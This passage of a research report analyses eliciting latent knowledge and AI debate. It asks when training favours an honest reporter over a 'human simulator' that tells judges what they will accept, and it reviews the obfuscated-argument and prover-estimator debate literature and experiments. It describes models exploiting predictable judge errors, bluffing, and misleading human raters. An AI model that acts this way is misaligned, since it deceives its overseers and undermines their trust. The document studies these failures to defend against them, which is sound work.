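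Hubinger thinks it "very plausibly" gets the bits back, since a world model that includes humans should include a lot of information about natural language. That would only make the two models about equally long, so something else would have to favour honesty. He also describes two kinds of world model for which even this rough equality would fail.

In one, the world model represents people at the level of neurons. It predicts what a person will say by working out which cells fire, and f− can read the predicted reply at the end of the calculation. The meaning of "commercial flight" is only implicit in the behaviour of a vast number of cells, so f+ cannot easily read it off and has to encode the meanings of words itself.

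In the other, the world model represents people at a higher level and includes the procedure by which they reason in words. Because the world model has to predict real people, this procedure includes their biases and mistakes. The shortest way for f+ to use the procedure is to copy all of it, but then f+ gives the same wrong answers as f−. An honest version would need extra bits to specify which parts are mistakes.

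Hubinger does not estimate how likely either case is. He then assumes that the simplicity prior alone will not make the models equal, so that he can test proposals for doing so. The neuron-level case seems less of a concern for a debater built on a language model, because the model learned about people from their writing, not from the workings of their brains. The case with the errors seems more relevant, because a language model learns the meaning of "supersonic airliner" partly from people who are wrong about supersonic airliners, and it has to predict their sentences too.

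### When the model's concepts differ from ours

All of this assumes that the world model contains people for the simulator to point to. Christiano and colleagues think the simulator would almost inevitably reuse some of the predictor's model of people if the predictor and the reporter train together, but they leave this out of their main argument. Even if a training method prevented that reuse, the simulator could still learn its own model of people, and they think it could still be shorter than an honest reporter.

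This version of the problem seems at first to favour honesty. A simulator that builds its own model of people must specify every human concept, how those concepts relate to one another, and how people draw conclusions from evidence. The direct translator needs to specify only how each human concept looks in the predictor's terms. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider a *complexity penalty*, a term added to the training loss that makes longer reporters score worse. They suggest strengthening it by training a separate reporter for each narrow type of question, or even for one exact question. An honest reporter that only says where diamonds are would need to translate just a few concepts, while a simulator would still need nearly the whole human model to answer that question correctly. If the narrow reporter is trustworthy, trainers might then require a general reporter to agree with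 it.

In their counterexample, the simulator's length depends only on how complicated the human model is, while the translator's length also depends on the predictor, because the translator has to start from the predictor's concepts, which may be nothing like ours. This difference is called *ontology mismatch*. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that describes the world as fundamental fields in constant change, while people think of solid objects that stay the same. If someone asks this system whether a chair is the same one they sat on a minute ago, the honest answer is yes, even though nothing in the system's own description stays the same. If someone has secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, the honest answer is no. The translator needs a rule, stated in terms of fields, that separates the two cases. The simulator can answer yes in both, because the person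 sees the same thing.

Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the room as solid bodies, the translator's job is fairly easy. If it represents molecules, the translator has to build bodies out of them first, and atoms or fields would add still more steps. With invented numbers, suppose the human model takes 50,000 bits, the translator from solid bodies takes 10,000, and each further layer adds 15,000. The translator then takes 25,000 bits for molecules, 40,000 for atoms and 55,000 for fields. The simulator stays at 50,000 bits throughout, so the honest reporter is shorter for the first three predictors and longer for the fourth.

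Christiano and colleagues also work through a more exact example based on Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with three live neighbours comes alive, and all other cells end up dead. The predictor knows these rules and reasons about individual cells. The people in this world see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. From the way the totals change, they infer that some objects stay still, some flicker, and some travel diagonally.

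To answer whether there is a diagonal traveller at a certain place, the translator has to check the grid for the exact pattern of cells that makes up the object. It must therefore store that pattern, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator stores only how people expect the objects to behave, and its length grows much more slowly. A pattern that fills a square 200 cells wide takes up to 40,000 bits to write out cell by cell, but "travels diagonally" is the same length for an object of any size. If the objects are large enough, the translator is the longer program.

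This comparison assumes that the translator stores every pattern in full. A shorter program might store a few facts about an object and search the predictor's model for something that fits them. Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for a predictor that reasons about quarks. The translator could store only the facts that diamond is a rare arrangement of quarks, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly, then search for a match. The search might take an enormous amount of computation, but description length counts only the instructions. If this worked, the translator's length would not have to grow with the predictor. But the search could also return "whatever makes people think that a diamond is there", which fits the same facts and is the simulator again. Christiano and colleagues don't know how to write a short rule that excludes it.

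The counterexample shows that the honest reporter can be longer, but it doesn't show how often it would be. In the method Christiano and colleagues use, one side proposes a training strategy and the other looks for any consistent situation, however unlikely, in which it fails. They describe the example of counting people through layers of physics as not particularly realistic, and they note that the layers could not continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. They don't expect AI systems to differ from people mainly in their physics, and if they did, they think the right translation would be relatively easy to pick out. They also don't think that real models reason with a single large Bayes net, but they expect messier models to have the same problem, though perhaps at a larger size. For example, a method that worked for Bayes nets of up to a billion parameters might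 work for realistic systems of up to a trillion.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about a mismatch in which a model's internal workings are useful for prediction but don't correspond to any concept people would recognise. They point to large language models, where researchers can make sense of some of the internal structure but not much of the rest. Translation may already be quite complex for such models. But they also consider it possible that language models mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to identify, in which case the translator could be short. They could not say whether ontology mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of the ELK problem. Christiano had also written that he was not very confident that honest answering was the more complex policy, and that the mapping between the model's concepts and people's might turn out to be simple.

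### The count for a debater

A reporter in the SmartVault only has to answer a question, but a debater has to win an argument. This changes how the simulator compares in length with the honest policy, mostly in the simulator's favor.

The argument for honesty under a complexity penalty was that the simulator needs a model of people and the translator doesn't. In a debate, the honest reporter needs one too, because it also has to persuade the judge. Let *T* be the length of the translator, *H* the length of the model of the judge, and *A* the length of the machinery that builds arguments. An honest question-answerer needs only *T*, so it is shorter than a simulator that needs *H* when *T* is less than *H*. An honest debater needs *T* + *H* + *A*. A simulator that debates needs *H* + *A* and a short rule for choosing the answer most likely to win. Both debaters need *H*, so the length of the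 judge model no longer affects which one is shorter.

It may even be possible to build a judge simulator from parts of an honest debater. Suppose the honest debater chooses its arguments by predicting how the judge will react to each one. If we remove the translator and use the same predictions to choose the answer too, we get a judge simulator. This is the nesting argument in reverse, and it has a similar weakness. An honest debater might not predict the judge at all, but persuade by fixed habits such as citing sources and answering every objection. Those habits might not help it choose an answer.

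In the running example, the persuasion module, which covers *H* and *A* together, takes 5,000 bits, and the translator takes 10,000. If the rule for choosing an answer takes 100 bits, the judge simulator takes 5,100 bits and the honest reporter 15,000. The honest reporter is 800 bits shorter than the belief-first liar but 9,900 bits longer than the simulator. Reusing the world model's knowledge of language could shorten the translator. If this saved 8,000 bits, the honest reporter would take 7,000 bits, still 1,900 more than the simulator.

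A judge simulator may need a more accurate model of the judge than an honest debater does. An honest debater uses the model only to decide how to argue for its answer, so a rough idea of what the judge finds convincing may be enough. A judge simulator also uses the model to choose which answer to defend, and when the two answers look about equally plausible, a small error in predicting the judge can put it on the losing side. Any extra detail it needs to choose a side makes its policy longer, although a more detailed model would also help an honest debater win more often.

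The opponent makes the simulator's task even harder, because the simulator has to predict how the judge will rate an answer after the opponent has attacked it. In self-play, it can anticipate the attacks by working out what it would say in the opponent's position. This takes a lot of computation but few instructions. It works well when the opponent is also a simulator, since both are looking for whatever will persuade the judge.

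The problem is harder against an honest opponent, whose attacks come from its beliefs, put into words by a translator. To predict those attacks exactly, the simulator would need a translator as well, which would raise its length to *T* + *H* + *A* plus the rule for choosing an answer, slightly more than the honest reporter's. Such a policy also works out what an honest debater would say before deciding what to say itself, so it is nearly a belief-first liar rather than a pure judge simulator, and the original nesting argument applies to it. A shorter simulator could do without the translator by working out which objection would do the most damage with this judge and assuming that the opponent will find it. This simulator would be too cautious about some false answers, and it would miss objections that depend on facts the judge hasn't considered, such as how long an expedited passport takes.

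The table gives the policy lengths in each of these situations, excluding the world model that every policy shares. When an honest reporter can reuse some of the world model's knowledge of language, *T* includes only the additional length it needs.

| Situation | Honest reporter | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions, and the simulator must build its own model of people | *T* | *H* |
| Answers questions, and the world model already contains people | *T* | a pointer |
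| Debates, and the simulator guesses at the most damaging objection | *T* + *H* + *A* | *H* + *A* + a rule for choosing |
| Debates, and the simulator predicts an honest opponent exactly | *T* + *H* + *A* | *T* + *H* + *A* + a rule for choosing |

Honesty has a large advantage only in the first row, and only if the model of people is much longer than the translator. In the last row, its advantage is the length of one short rule. Opposition can therefore bring the two policies close in length, but it can't give the honest reporter a large advantage unless the simulator needs a much better model of the judge.

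Most of these parts might not add to the length of a debater's policy if the debater is built on a language model, because the model already has them. If we again compare instructions to the model, "argue for the true answer" and "argue for the winning answer" are both five words long. The honest policy is about 70 bits shorter than the belief-first liar but about the same length as the simulator, so even a slight difference in reward would decide between the honest policy and the simulator. But the short honest instruction works only if the word "true" leads the model to its own beliefs. In text written by people, "true" very often marks what the writer believes, and a model could follow the instruction by giving the answer that a well-informed person would call true. The model would then still be simulating a person, though one better informed than the judge.

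Debate could still help in another way, by improving the judge whom the simulator predicts. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the SmartVault's camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of by looking for them. Someone exploits weakness number 9, and an observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. In a debate, the opponent could name number 9. A simulator that predicted the judge's unaided opinion would lose, so training would favour one that checks for all hundred, and on those cases the new simulator would answer as an honest reporter would. It would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows, such as an unfamiliar fact about transistors that lets harmless-looking operations corrupt the camera's memory.

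A sufficiently good debate might explain the transistors too. For the sake of argument, Christiano and colleagues assume that debate and related methods teach people as well as such methods possibly could. Even then, they argue, training may give a model knowledge that would take far more resources to explain than to learn. They think a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily take far more resources to train than a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In that case, the simulator would predict the best-informed judge that the available training resources could produce, and that judge would still know less than the model. They present this as plausible, not proven, and leave room for an argument that people could learn anything gradient descent can learn by doing science.

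The length of the translator probably varies a lot between questions. A language model learned what "commercial flight" means from the way people use the words, so its concept is likely to be close to the judge's, and reporting what it believes about the Concorde should take few extra bits. A model that learned about proteins from millions of measurements, without human explanations, might need a long translator to report what it knows. Debate is meant for questions that the judge can't check alone, and at least some of those will be like the protein case.

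## When honest reporting loses points with the judge

Besides *L*, the length of a policy, the selection rule includes *l*, the average loss per question. This puts the honest reporter at a disadvantage that a shorter translator would not remove. When the judge rejects what the model believes, the honest reporter loses the debate, while the judge simulator gives the answer the judge will accept and wins. These losses add up for as long as training continues, while the difference in length counts only once.

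### The break-even point

Christiano points out that a network might learn to predict its trainers even if honest reporting is the shorter policy. If people keep collecting training data, sometimes make mistakes that a model can predict, and neither fix nor ignore them, then enough data will select the policy that reproduces the mistakes, however strongly the inductive bias favours honesty. Christiano and colleagues also point out that people produced the labels in the SmartVault example, so simulating those people is in some sense the correct way to produce more labels.

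The selection rule shows how much data is enough. Let *D* be the honest reporter's head start in bits, and *d* the extra loss it suffers per question, averaged over all the training questions. After *n* questions it has lost *n* × *d* bits more than its rival. It stays ahead while this is less than *D*, and the two policies draw level after

*N* = *D* ÷ *d*

questions. *N* is the break-even point.

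Suppose the head start is 2,000 bits and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 2% of questions. On those questions, the honest policy gives the winning answer a probability of 1/10, for a loss of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, while the rival predicts the judge and has almost no loss. The two policies have the same loss on the other 98%. So *d* is 0.02 × 3.32, or about 0.066 bits per question, and *N* is about 30,000 questions. This result depends little on the rival's confidence. If both policies always give their own answer a probability of 90%, the break-even point rises only to about 31,500 questions.

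The ranking changes abruptly. A thousand questions past the break-even point, the rival leads by 66 bits, which makes it 2^66 times as likely under the rule.

The table repeats the calculation for other error rates and for two smaller head starts, 800 bits and 70 bits. The honest reporter's lead over the belief-first liar shrank to 800 bits once the liar could use obfuscated arguments, and 70 bits is the rough figure for a debater built on a language model.

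| Judge's exploitable errors | Head start of 2,000 bits | 800 bits | 70 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30,000 questions | 12,000 | 1,050 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 24,000 | 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 600,000 | 240,000 | 21,000 |
| 0 | never | never | never |

The table also shows that the honest reporter's head start offsets a fixed number of the judge's mistakes. At 3.32 bits per mistake, a 2,000-bit head start offsets about 600 wrong verdicts, whether they occur within 30,000 questions or 600,000. Halving the judge's error rate therefore doubles the number of questions before the reversal but does not prevent it. To keep the honest reporter ahead, trainers must either stop before the break-even point or leave the judge with no errors that a policy can exploit. If the simulator is shorter to begin with, as it is when the translator is long, there is no reversal, and the judge's errors only widen the simulator's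 lead.

The numbers depend on an assumed conversion from lost debates to bits, because debate training gives rewards rather than bits. If a lost debate counts as one bit instead of 3.32, the 30,000 questions in the first row become 100,000.

### Which mistakes count

A mistake by the judge helps the simulator only if the simulator can predict it. Suppose the judge presses the wrong button at random on 2% of questions. The simulator can't foresee which ones, so it loses on them as often as the honest reporter does, and *d* is zero. A policy could memorise the mistakes instead, but singling out one question among 30,000 takes about 15 bits and saves only 3.32. A rule about the judge saves much more for its length, because one short statement can predict many mistakes. For example, "This judge thinks supersonic airliners never entered service" predicts wrong verdicts about the crash in 2000,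 American aviation policy in the 1970s, and anything else the belief affects.

The rival doesn't have to be a complete simulator either. It could be an honest reporter with one added 200-bit rule that makes it go along with a misconception responsible for wrong verdicts on 0.5% of questions. The rule saves about 0.017 bits per question, so it makes up for its own length after about 12,000 questions, well before the 2,000-bit head start is used up. By this arithmetic, a mostly honest policy could pick up such rules one at a time and gradually lose its honesty.

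Researchers disagree about how serious data errors are. Christiano and colleagues report that some writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, treat them as the core obstacle. Yudkowsky expected that for a sufficiently powerful AI system, the best way to predict a person's labels would always involve modelling that person. Christiano and colleagues are more worried about inductive bias. They argue that any training strategy that favours the honest reporter when the data are perfect will still favour it when they are slightly imperfect. They add that nobody can tell how large this "margin of error" is until such a strategy exists. In the terms used here, the margin is *D* divided by the penalty for a mistake, and it exists only if *D* is positive.

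They also think the error rate can be very low. Training on a billion questions without a single mistake would require an error rate of around one in a billion, which they consider potentially achievable with realistic care, though perhaps too expensive to apply to every question. Trainers could instead look for the few examples that have an unusually large influence on how the reporter answers in confusing situations, and discard or relabel them. A more efficient learner would also help. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the honest reporter, any error rate well below one in 10,000 would do. But one obvious way to learn faster is to let the reporter reuse the predictor's machinery, including its model of people, and that could favour the simulator. The honest reporter is also complicated in the hardest cases, so training it may take a lot of data.

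### What an opponent can correct

Another of their proposals, which is close to debate, is to train an AI critic to point out ways a person's answer might be wrong. It is acceptable for the critic to often leave the person too unsure to judge, as long as enough confident judgments remain. They expect the critic's task to be relatively easy for an AI that can already predict what will happen and what people will think about it, since it must have a fairly clear picture of where people go wrong.

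In a debate, the opponent is rewarded for correcting the judge's errors, so the error rate in the formula is the judge's error rate after the opponent has spoken. Suppose the judge would be wrong on 10% of questions without an opponent. The 2,000-bit head start would then last for 6,000 questions. If the opponent corrects four out of five of these errors, the judge is wrong on only 2% of questions and the head start lasts for 30,000. In the Concorde debate, an opponent who mentions the plane's more than twenty years of scheduled passenger flights gives the judge a reason to drop the belief the simulator was relying on.

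Obfuscated arguments undo some of this. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but cannot show where the argument fails, so the judge has two long cases and no visible flaw in either. The judge will probably fall back on whichever answer seemed more plausible at the start, which is what a simulator predicts. If obfuscation works on half of the questions the opponent would otherwise have corrected, the error rate goes back up from 2% to 6%, and the break-even point falls to about 10,000 questions.

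### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol meant to remove this advantage for dishonest debaters. In older protocols, the honest opponent had to choose which part of a dishonest argument to attack, and lost if it couldn't find the flaw. The new protocol asks the opponent, called the estimator, only to express a reasonable degree of doubt.

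1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states how probable a yes is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities decides, for scoring purposes only, which subclaims hold and whether the main claim follows.
4. If Bob's new probabilities disagree with his earlier one in the direction Alice named, she gains reward on average and he loses the same amount.
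5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the process repeats for that subclaim. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Rewards grow each round, so if Bob lies early and tells the truth later, the penalty for the inconsistency exceeds his earlier gains.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same thing in the next round, he is off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error and on whether she has guessed its direction, so she earns almost nothing. The paper proves that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.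 The computation he needs rises exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so this number has to stay small.

The guarantee for an honest Alice assumes that she can correctly answer every subclaim her argument raises, and that the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of subclaims cause only proportionately small errors in the conclusion. The paper's example is the claim that most published studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so the claim has a stability constant of 4. A smaller constant means a more stable argument. A proof in which each of 100 steps must hold has a constant of 100, because a 1% chance of error in every step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong.

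If the only honest argument for a true answer is unstable, the protocol rejects it. The honest reporter loses reward, but a rival cannot collect that reward by defending a falsehood, because the limit on a dishonest prover's average reward does not depend on stability. The rejection therefore helps the simulator much less than a wrong verdict in its favour would.

With a stability constant of 4, three rounds of splitting and a final human judgment, the honest prover is guaranteed a reward of only 1/256 per question. The paper's equilibrium theorem then guarantees correct answers on 95% of questions only if both assumptions hold on all but about one question in 25,600. The small reward could also slow selection for honesty. If a simulator answers falsely on 2% of questions, the guaranteed gap between it and an honest prover is at most 0.00008 of a unit of reward per question. If each unit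 of reward counts for one bit, a gap that small would take well over 100 million questions to cancel the simulator's 9,900-bit lead from the earlier count. The real gap could be much larger, but even if honesty wins in equilibrium, a shorter rival could still stay ahead for a long time.

An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the repaired proof.

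Beth Barnes, who first described the obfuscated arguments problem in detail, raised a different objection in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the post that announced the protocol. She admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she called the paper's title a bit misleading. As she saw it, the original difficulty was to tell good long arguments from bad ones, since a judge could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a protocol that accepts an honest argument that is large and unstable when written out, if the debaters have some quicker way of knowing which part to examine.

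Another commenter asked what would happen if people were biased, for example by always rating gloomy claims as improbable. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could steer the debate towards gloomy ones. Bob would have to disagree with the human judge or contradict himself, and would lose either way. Irving replied that systematic human bias can break the method's safety and called it a big issue, though some protocols may resist certain kinds of error. This is the more serious gap for the break-even point. The protocol deals with flaws that the opponent cannot find, but its last round still relies on a person's judgment, and a simulator can exploit a predictable error there as much as before.

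There is also little evidence that models can learn to play the game. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models of one to eight billion parameters as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with larger models as the final judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy hovered around 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover's policy barely changed, its rewards stayed mostly negative, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not regard this as a refutation, and blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. But they also list small models and shallow debates as likely causes, and their experiment cannot separate these. The models failed before anyone tried to obfuscate, so the protocol's defence against obfuscation remains untested.

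### Win rates and judge accuracy up to 2024

When researchers assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, the judge's accuracy equals the win rate of the debater defending the truth. At 75% accuracy, the false side wins a quarter of the debates.

The early language-model experiments mostly used long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Julian Michael, who worked on several of them, reviews the results up to late 2024 in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. His group hired about half of New York University's debate team to argue before human judges. The judges were more accurate than in consultancy, where there is no opponent, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

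Anthropic reported training both debaters and judge in its debate update for autumn 2023. Versions of its Claude 2 model each wrote one argument about a story hidden from the judge, without seeing the opponent's argument. A program marked which quotations came from the text. The debaters' reward depended on how strongly the judge preferred their answer, while the judge learned from the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%.

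The false side still won more than a fifth of the debates after training. The judge's accuracy also fell sharply when one debater was stronger than the other, though less so for the trained judge. Making both debaters stronger together had no clear effect on accuracy.

In 2024, however, Akbir Khan and his co-authors reported that as AI debaters got better at winning, the judge got better at finding the truth. The trend was the opposite in consultancy, although Michael notes that the AI judge in that comparison believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Later that year, Samuel Arnesen, Michael and others trained a Llama model to debate by self-play, with a judge whose confidence they had calibrated. Debate was the only protocol they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

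Another 2024 study, which Kenton and others at Google DeepMind ran before their training experiment, was less favourable to debate. When the debaters had no hidden text to quote from, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question without one. So some of the earlier gains probably came from giving the judge evidence it lacked.

Problems from ignoring judge errors were also appearing in ordinary training on human ratings. According to Michael, it is well documented that such training can reward a model for misleading its evaluators, and Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that models had learned to mislead human raters. In this report's terms, the raters' mistakes had given the models higher scores than accurate answers would have earned.

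### Experiments since 2025

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 judge AI debates over factual claims on the subject. Debate raised the judges' accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. Language models role-playing people with such beliefs judged more accurately than the people did, at 78.5% against 70.1%.

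In 2026, Carro and colleagues found no such advantage for AI judges. Their debates made human judges more accurate, but the results were mixed for models that judged without being told to hold a particular belief. GPT-5.2 became more accurate and Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though the decline fell just short of statistical significance. The table compares these results with the earlier one from Anthropic. Its last column gives the break-even point for a 2,000-bit head start if a rival could predict every wrong verdict.

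| Judge | Accuracy without the debate | With the debate | False side's win rate | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, trained judge (2023) | 67.0% | 77.7% | 22% | 2,700 questions |
| Carro and colleagues, people (2026) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 42% | 1,400 |
| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 (2026) | 84.9% | 90.4% | 10% | 6,300 |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 (2026) | 85.3% | 79.0% | 21% | 2,900 |

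These break-even points are lower bounds, because no rival could predict every wrong verdict. Carro and colleagues also picked little-known subjects and balanced the human judges so that about half started with a false belief, which makes their human figures worse than those for a typical question. But some errors may well be predictable, since the researchers found that judges who held a false general belief about a subject were more likely to accept specific false statements that followed from it. Even if only a tenth of GPT-5.2's errors were predictable, the break-even point would be about 63,000 questions. It would pass a million only if predictable errors fell to about 0.06% of questions.

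Debaters can also choose their own answers instead of being assigned sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup in which one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and another, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution unopposed. Adding the critic raised the judge's score for three of five pairs of models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. It made no measurable difference for the other two pairs.

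On the three pairs where debate helped, the gain came mainly from the judge endorsing wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The rate at which it rejected correct solutions stayed roughly the same. When the model knows the right answer, an honest reporter loses reward only if the judge rejects that answer, which the critic did little to prevent. When the model does not know, an honest reporter has to admit its doubt, while a simulator can bluff. Bluffing earns less reward when the judge endorses fewer wrong answers. This kind of debate therefore does more to discourage bluffing than to protect true answers that the judge finds implausible.

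Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairs where debate failed, the judge tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as if it were testimony, and verified less than it had without a critic. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. It would suggest that debate works worst where the judge most needs it, since an objection is useful only to the extent that the judge can check it. A single critique worked about as well as a full exchange with rebuttals, though the researchers did not test whether rebuttals matter during training.

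Using several judges can make their errors harder to exploit. Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of weighted votes by groups of people rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with more judges. When similar AI judges discussed a case, minorities with the right answer switched more often than minorities with the wrong answer, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. On diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often. Voting removes errors that differ from one judge to the next, so it cannot help much when all the judges are versions of the same model and make the same mistake.

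None of these 2025 and 2026 experiments trained the debaters, but Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 studies that did. Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge and improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the Google DeepMind experiment, debate training reduced this exploitation compared with training on the judge's verdict alone. Both results fit the arithmetic above, in which opposition lowers *d* but not to zero.

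A low error rate on verdicts may not be enough. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a protocol can produce a correct verdict from locally accurate statements and still leave the debaters free to choose what else the transcript conveys. How they frame true evidence can change the judge's interpretation of it and influence later decisions. A debater could therefore win one question honestly but leave the judge with a misconception that makes a false answer more likely to win the next.

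## Training changes meant to favour honest reporting

Better judging reduces what a simulator can gain from the judge's mistakes, but it does nothing about a simulator that is shorter than the honest reporter to begin with. Trainers could deal with that by changing what training counts as a cost, which adds a third term to the selection rule:

*L* + *n* × *l* + *R*

Here *R* is a penalty that depends on how a policy works out its answers. When the honest reporter and the simulator give the same answers throughout training, their losses are equal, and training favours whichever has the smaller *L* + *R*. The trainer therefore needs a penalty that a simulator must incur and an honest reporter can avoid.

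Penalising length more heavily fails when the model's concepts are far from ours, because the translator is then a longer program than the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues tried four other penalties on the SmartVault's reporter and looked for a counterexample to each.

### Four penalties and their counterexamples

The human simulator has to run inference through a whole model of a person to answer even one question. The direct translator can look the answer up, because the predictor has already computed the diamond's location. A penalty on computation time should therefore favour the translator.

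This reverses if the predictor is large enough. If it tracks ten trillion variables, finding the diamond among them could take more steps than simulating a person, whose model of the world stays the same size. But the amount of computation the simulator needs isn't really fixed either. Drawing conclusions from evidence can be extremely hard, so that amount depends on how much inference the simulator does, while the translator reuses inference the predictor has already done. The translator's saving may grow as predictors grow.

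The saving matters only if the simulator needs a lot of computation to answer the training questions well. Impossible questions, such as what an encrypted message says, don't help because neither reporter can answer them. People also have to label the answers, so the range of useful questions is fairly narrow. Translation must also save more time than any shortcut available to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that some set of questions meets these conditions, and they found this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

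A related penalty depends on when the predictor computes the variables that a reporter reads. The predictor computes the footage last, after the facts about the diamond, so a reporter that needs the footage looks suspicious. Trainers could penalise a reporter for all the computation behind the variables it reads. They would also have to count the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work itself. Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the later computation of the rip to tell that a person would notice.

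A more careful robber defeats this penalty by tampering with the camera first and stealing the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once he controls the camera, the predictor can determine that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A reporter can save computation by stopping as soon as it finds evidence either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it stayed. Training can select this shortcut if it ever helps, and the reporter will then say that the stolen diamond is safe.

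Another penalty relies on a translator being specific to one predictor. A translator might look for the diamond by testing whether variable 38 equals variable 187, which gives nonsense in a predictor where those variables stand for something else. A simulator needs only the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents footage in the same way. Trainers could therefore penalise reporters more heavily the more predictors they work with. A simulator can avoid this penalty by storing a description of one predictor and answering nonsense when used with any other. The description may be short even if the predictor is huge, since a predictor that tracks every atom needs only a few physical laws.

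The last penalty compares a reporter's answers on different inputs. Two robberies might be nearly identical, except that the camera shows the tampering in only one. A simulator reports tampering only in that one, and a person who sees both answers may wonder why they differ. If trainers choose the comparisons at random, the simulator has no information about which other cases its answer must fit, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Answering honestly might then take the least computation.

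When training includes such checks, a dishonest reporter looks for a set of answers that will pass them, instead of imitating a person's answer to each question. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false set would always pass, since otherwise consistency would be enough to establish the truth. They also think a reporter could sometimes find one without much computation, because the checks depend mostly on how people think and not on the size of the predictor. They call this argument "very far from watertight" and leave open the possibility that some check might give the translator a large advantage.

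Despite the counterexamples, they ended up more optimistic. They had first thought the core of the problem was finding any training loss that prefers the translator, but several of these ideas seemed able to handle the simplest version of the difficulty. They thought speed penalties gave the translator a meaningful advantage, and that penalizing reporters that work with many predictors was promising when the reporter is much simpler than the predictor. Christiano put the chance that the worst case is solvable at about 50%.

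In 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for further ideas and received 197 proposals. One group of proposals builds on a hope common among machine-learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each later update is small. Trainers would build a series of gradually more capable predictors and reward each new reporter for differing little from the previous one. For a simple enough predictor, the translator may well be the shortest reporter, in which case the first reporter in the series would be honest.

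The counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, it might first track cells and later also track gliders, the patterns that travel diagonally. Even if it relies on gliders only a little at first, an honest reporter immediately needs a complete way to translate them into human terms. Adding a simulator of human answers for those cases could be simpler. The reporter would then be honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and imitate people about the rest.

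### Making the translator pay for itself

Before the SmartVault work, Christiano proposed changing the prior to close the gap between the translator's 10,000 bits and the simulator's 1,000. He suggested counting the bits for knowledge of language once, in the translator, and using that knowledge to shorten the description of people inside the world model, whose total length is *N* bits.

The model has two outputs, or heads. The honest head translates from the world model, and the mimic head predicts what a person would say. The prior draws the model in two stages:

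1. It draws both heads and half of the world model, leaving out all the facts about how people answer questions. This costs *N*/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. It draws the other half, which includes the people, and keeps redrawing until the two heads agree on every training question.

Redrawing makes the second stage cheaper. If one draw in eight passes the test, each passing draw becomes eight times as likely, which is a refund of three bits. Here the heads agree only if the people in the world model use language as the translator does. Suppose that random people do so with a probability of 2^(−10,000), the same as the chance of drawing the right translator. Passing the test then refunds 10,000 bits, and the total is

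(*N*/2 + 11,000) + (*N*/2 − 10,000) = *N* + 1,000

This refund equals the length of the simulator. A model with two mimic heads gets no refund, because its heads agree no matter what the people are like. A reader thought that the refund should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the heads. Christiano replied that the refund depends only on how rarely random people would answer correctly, so the length of the pointer doesn't matter.

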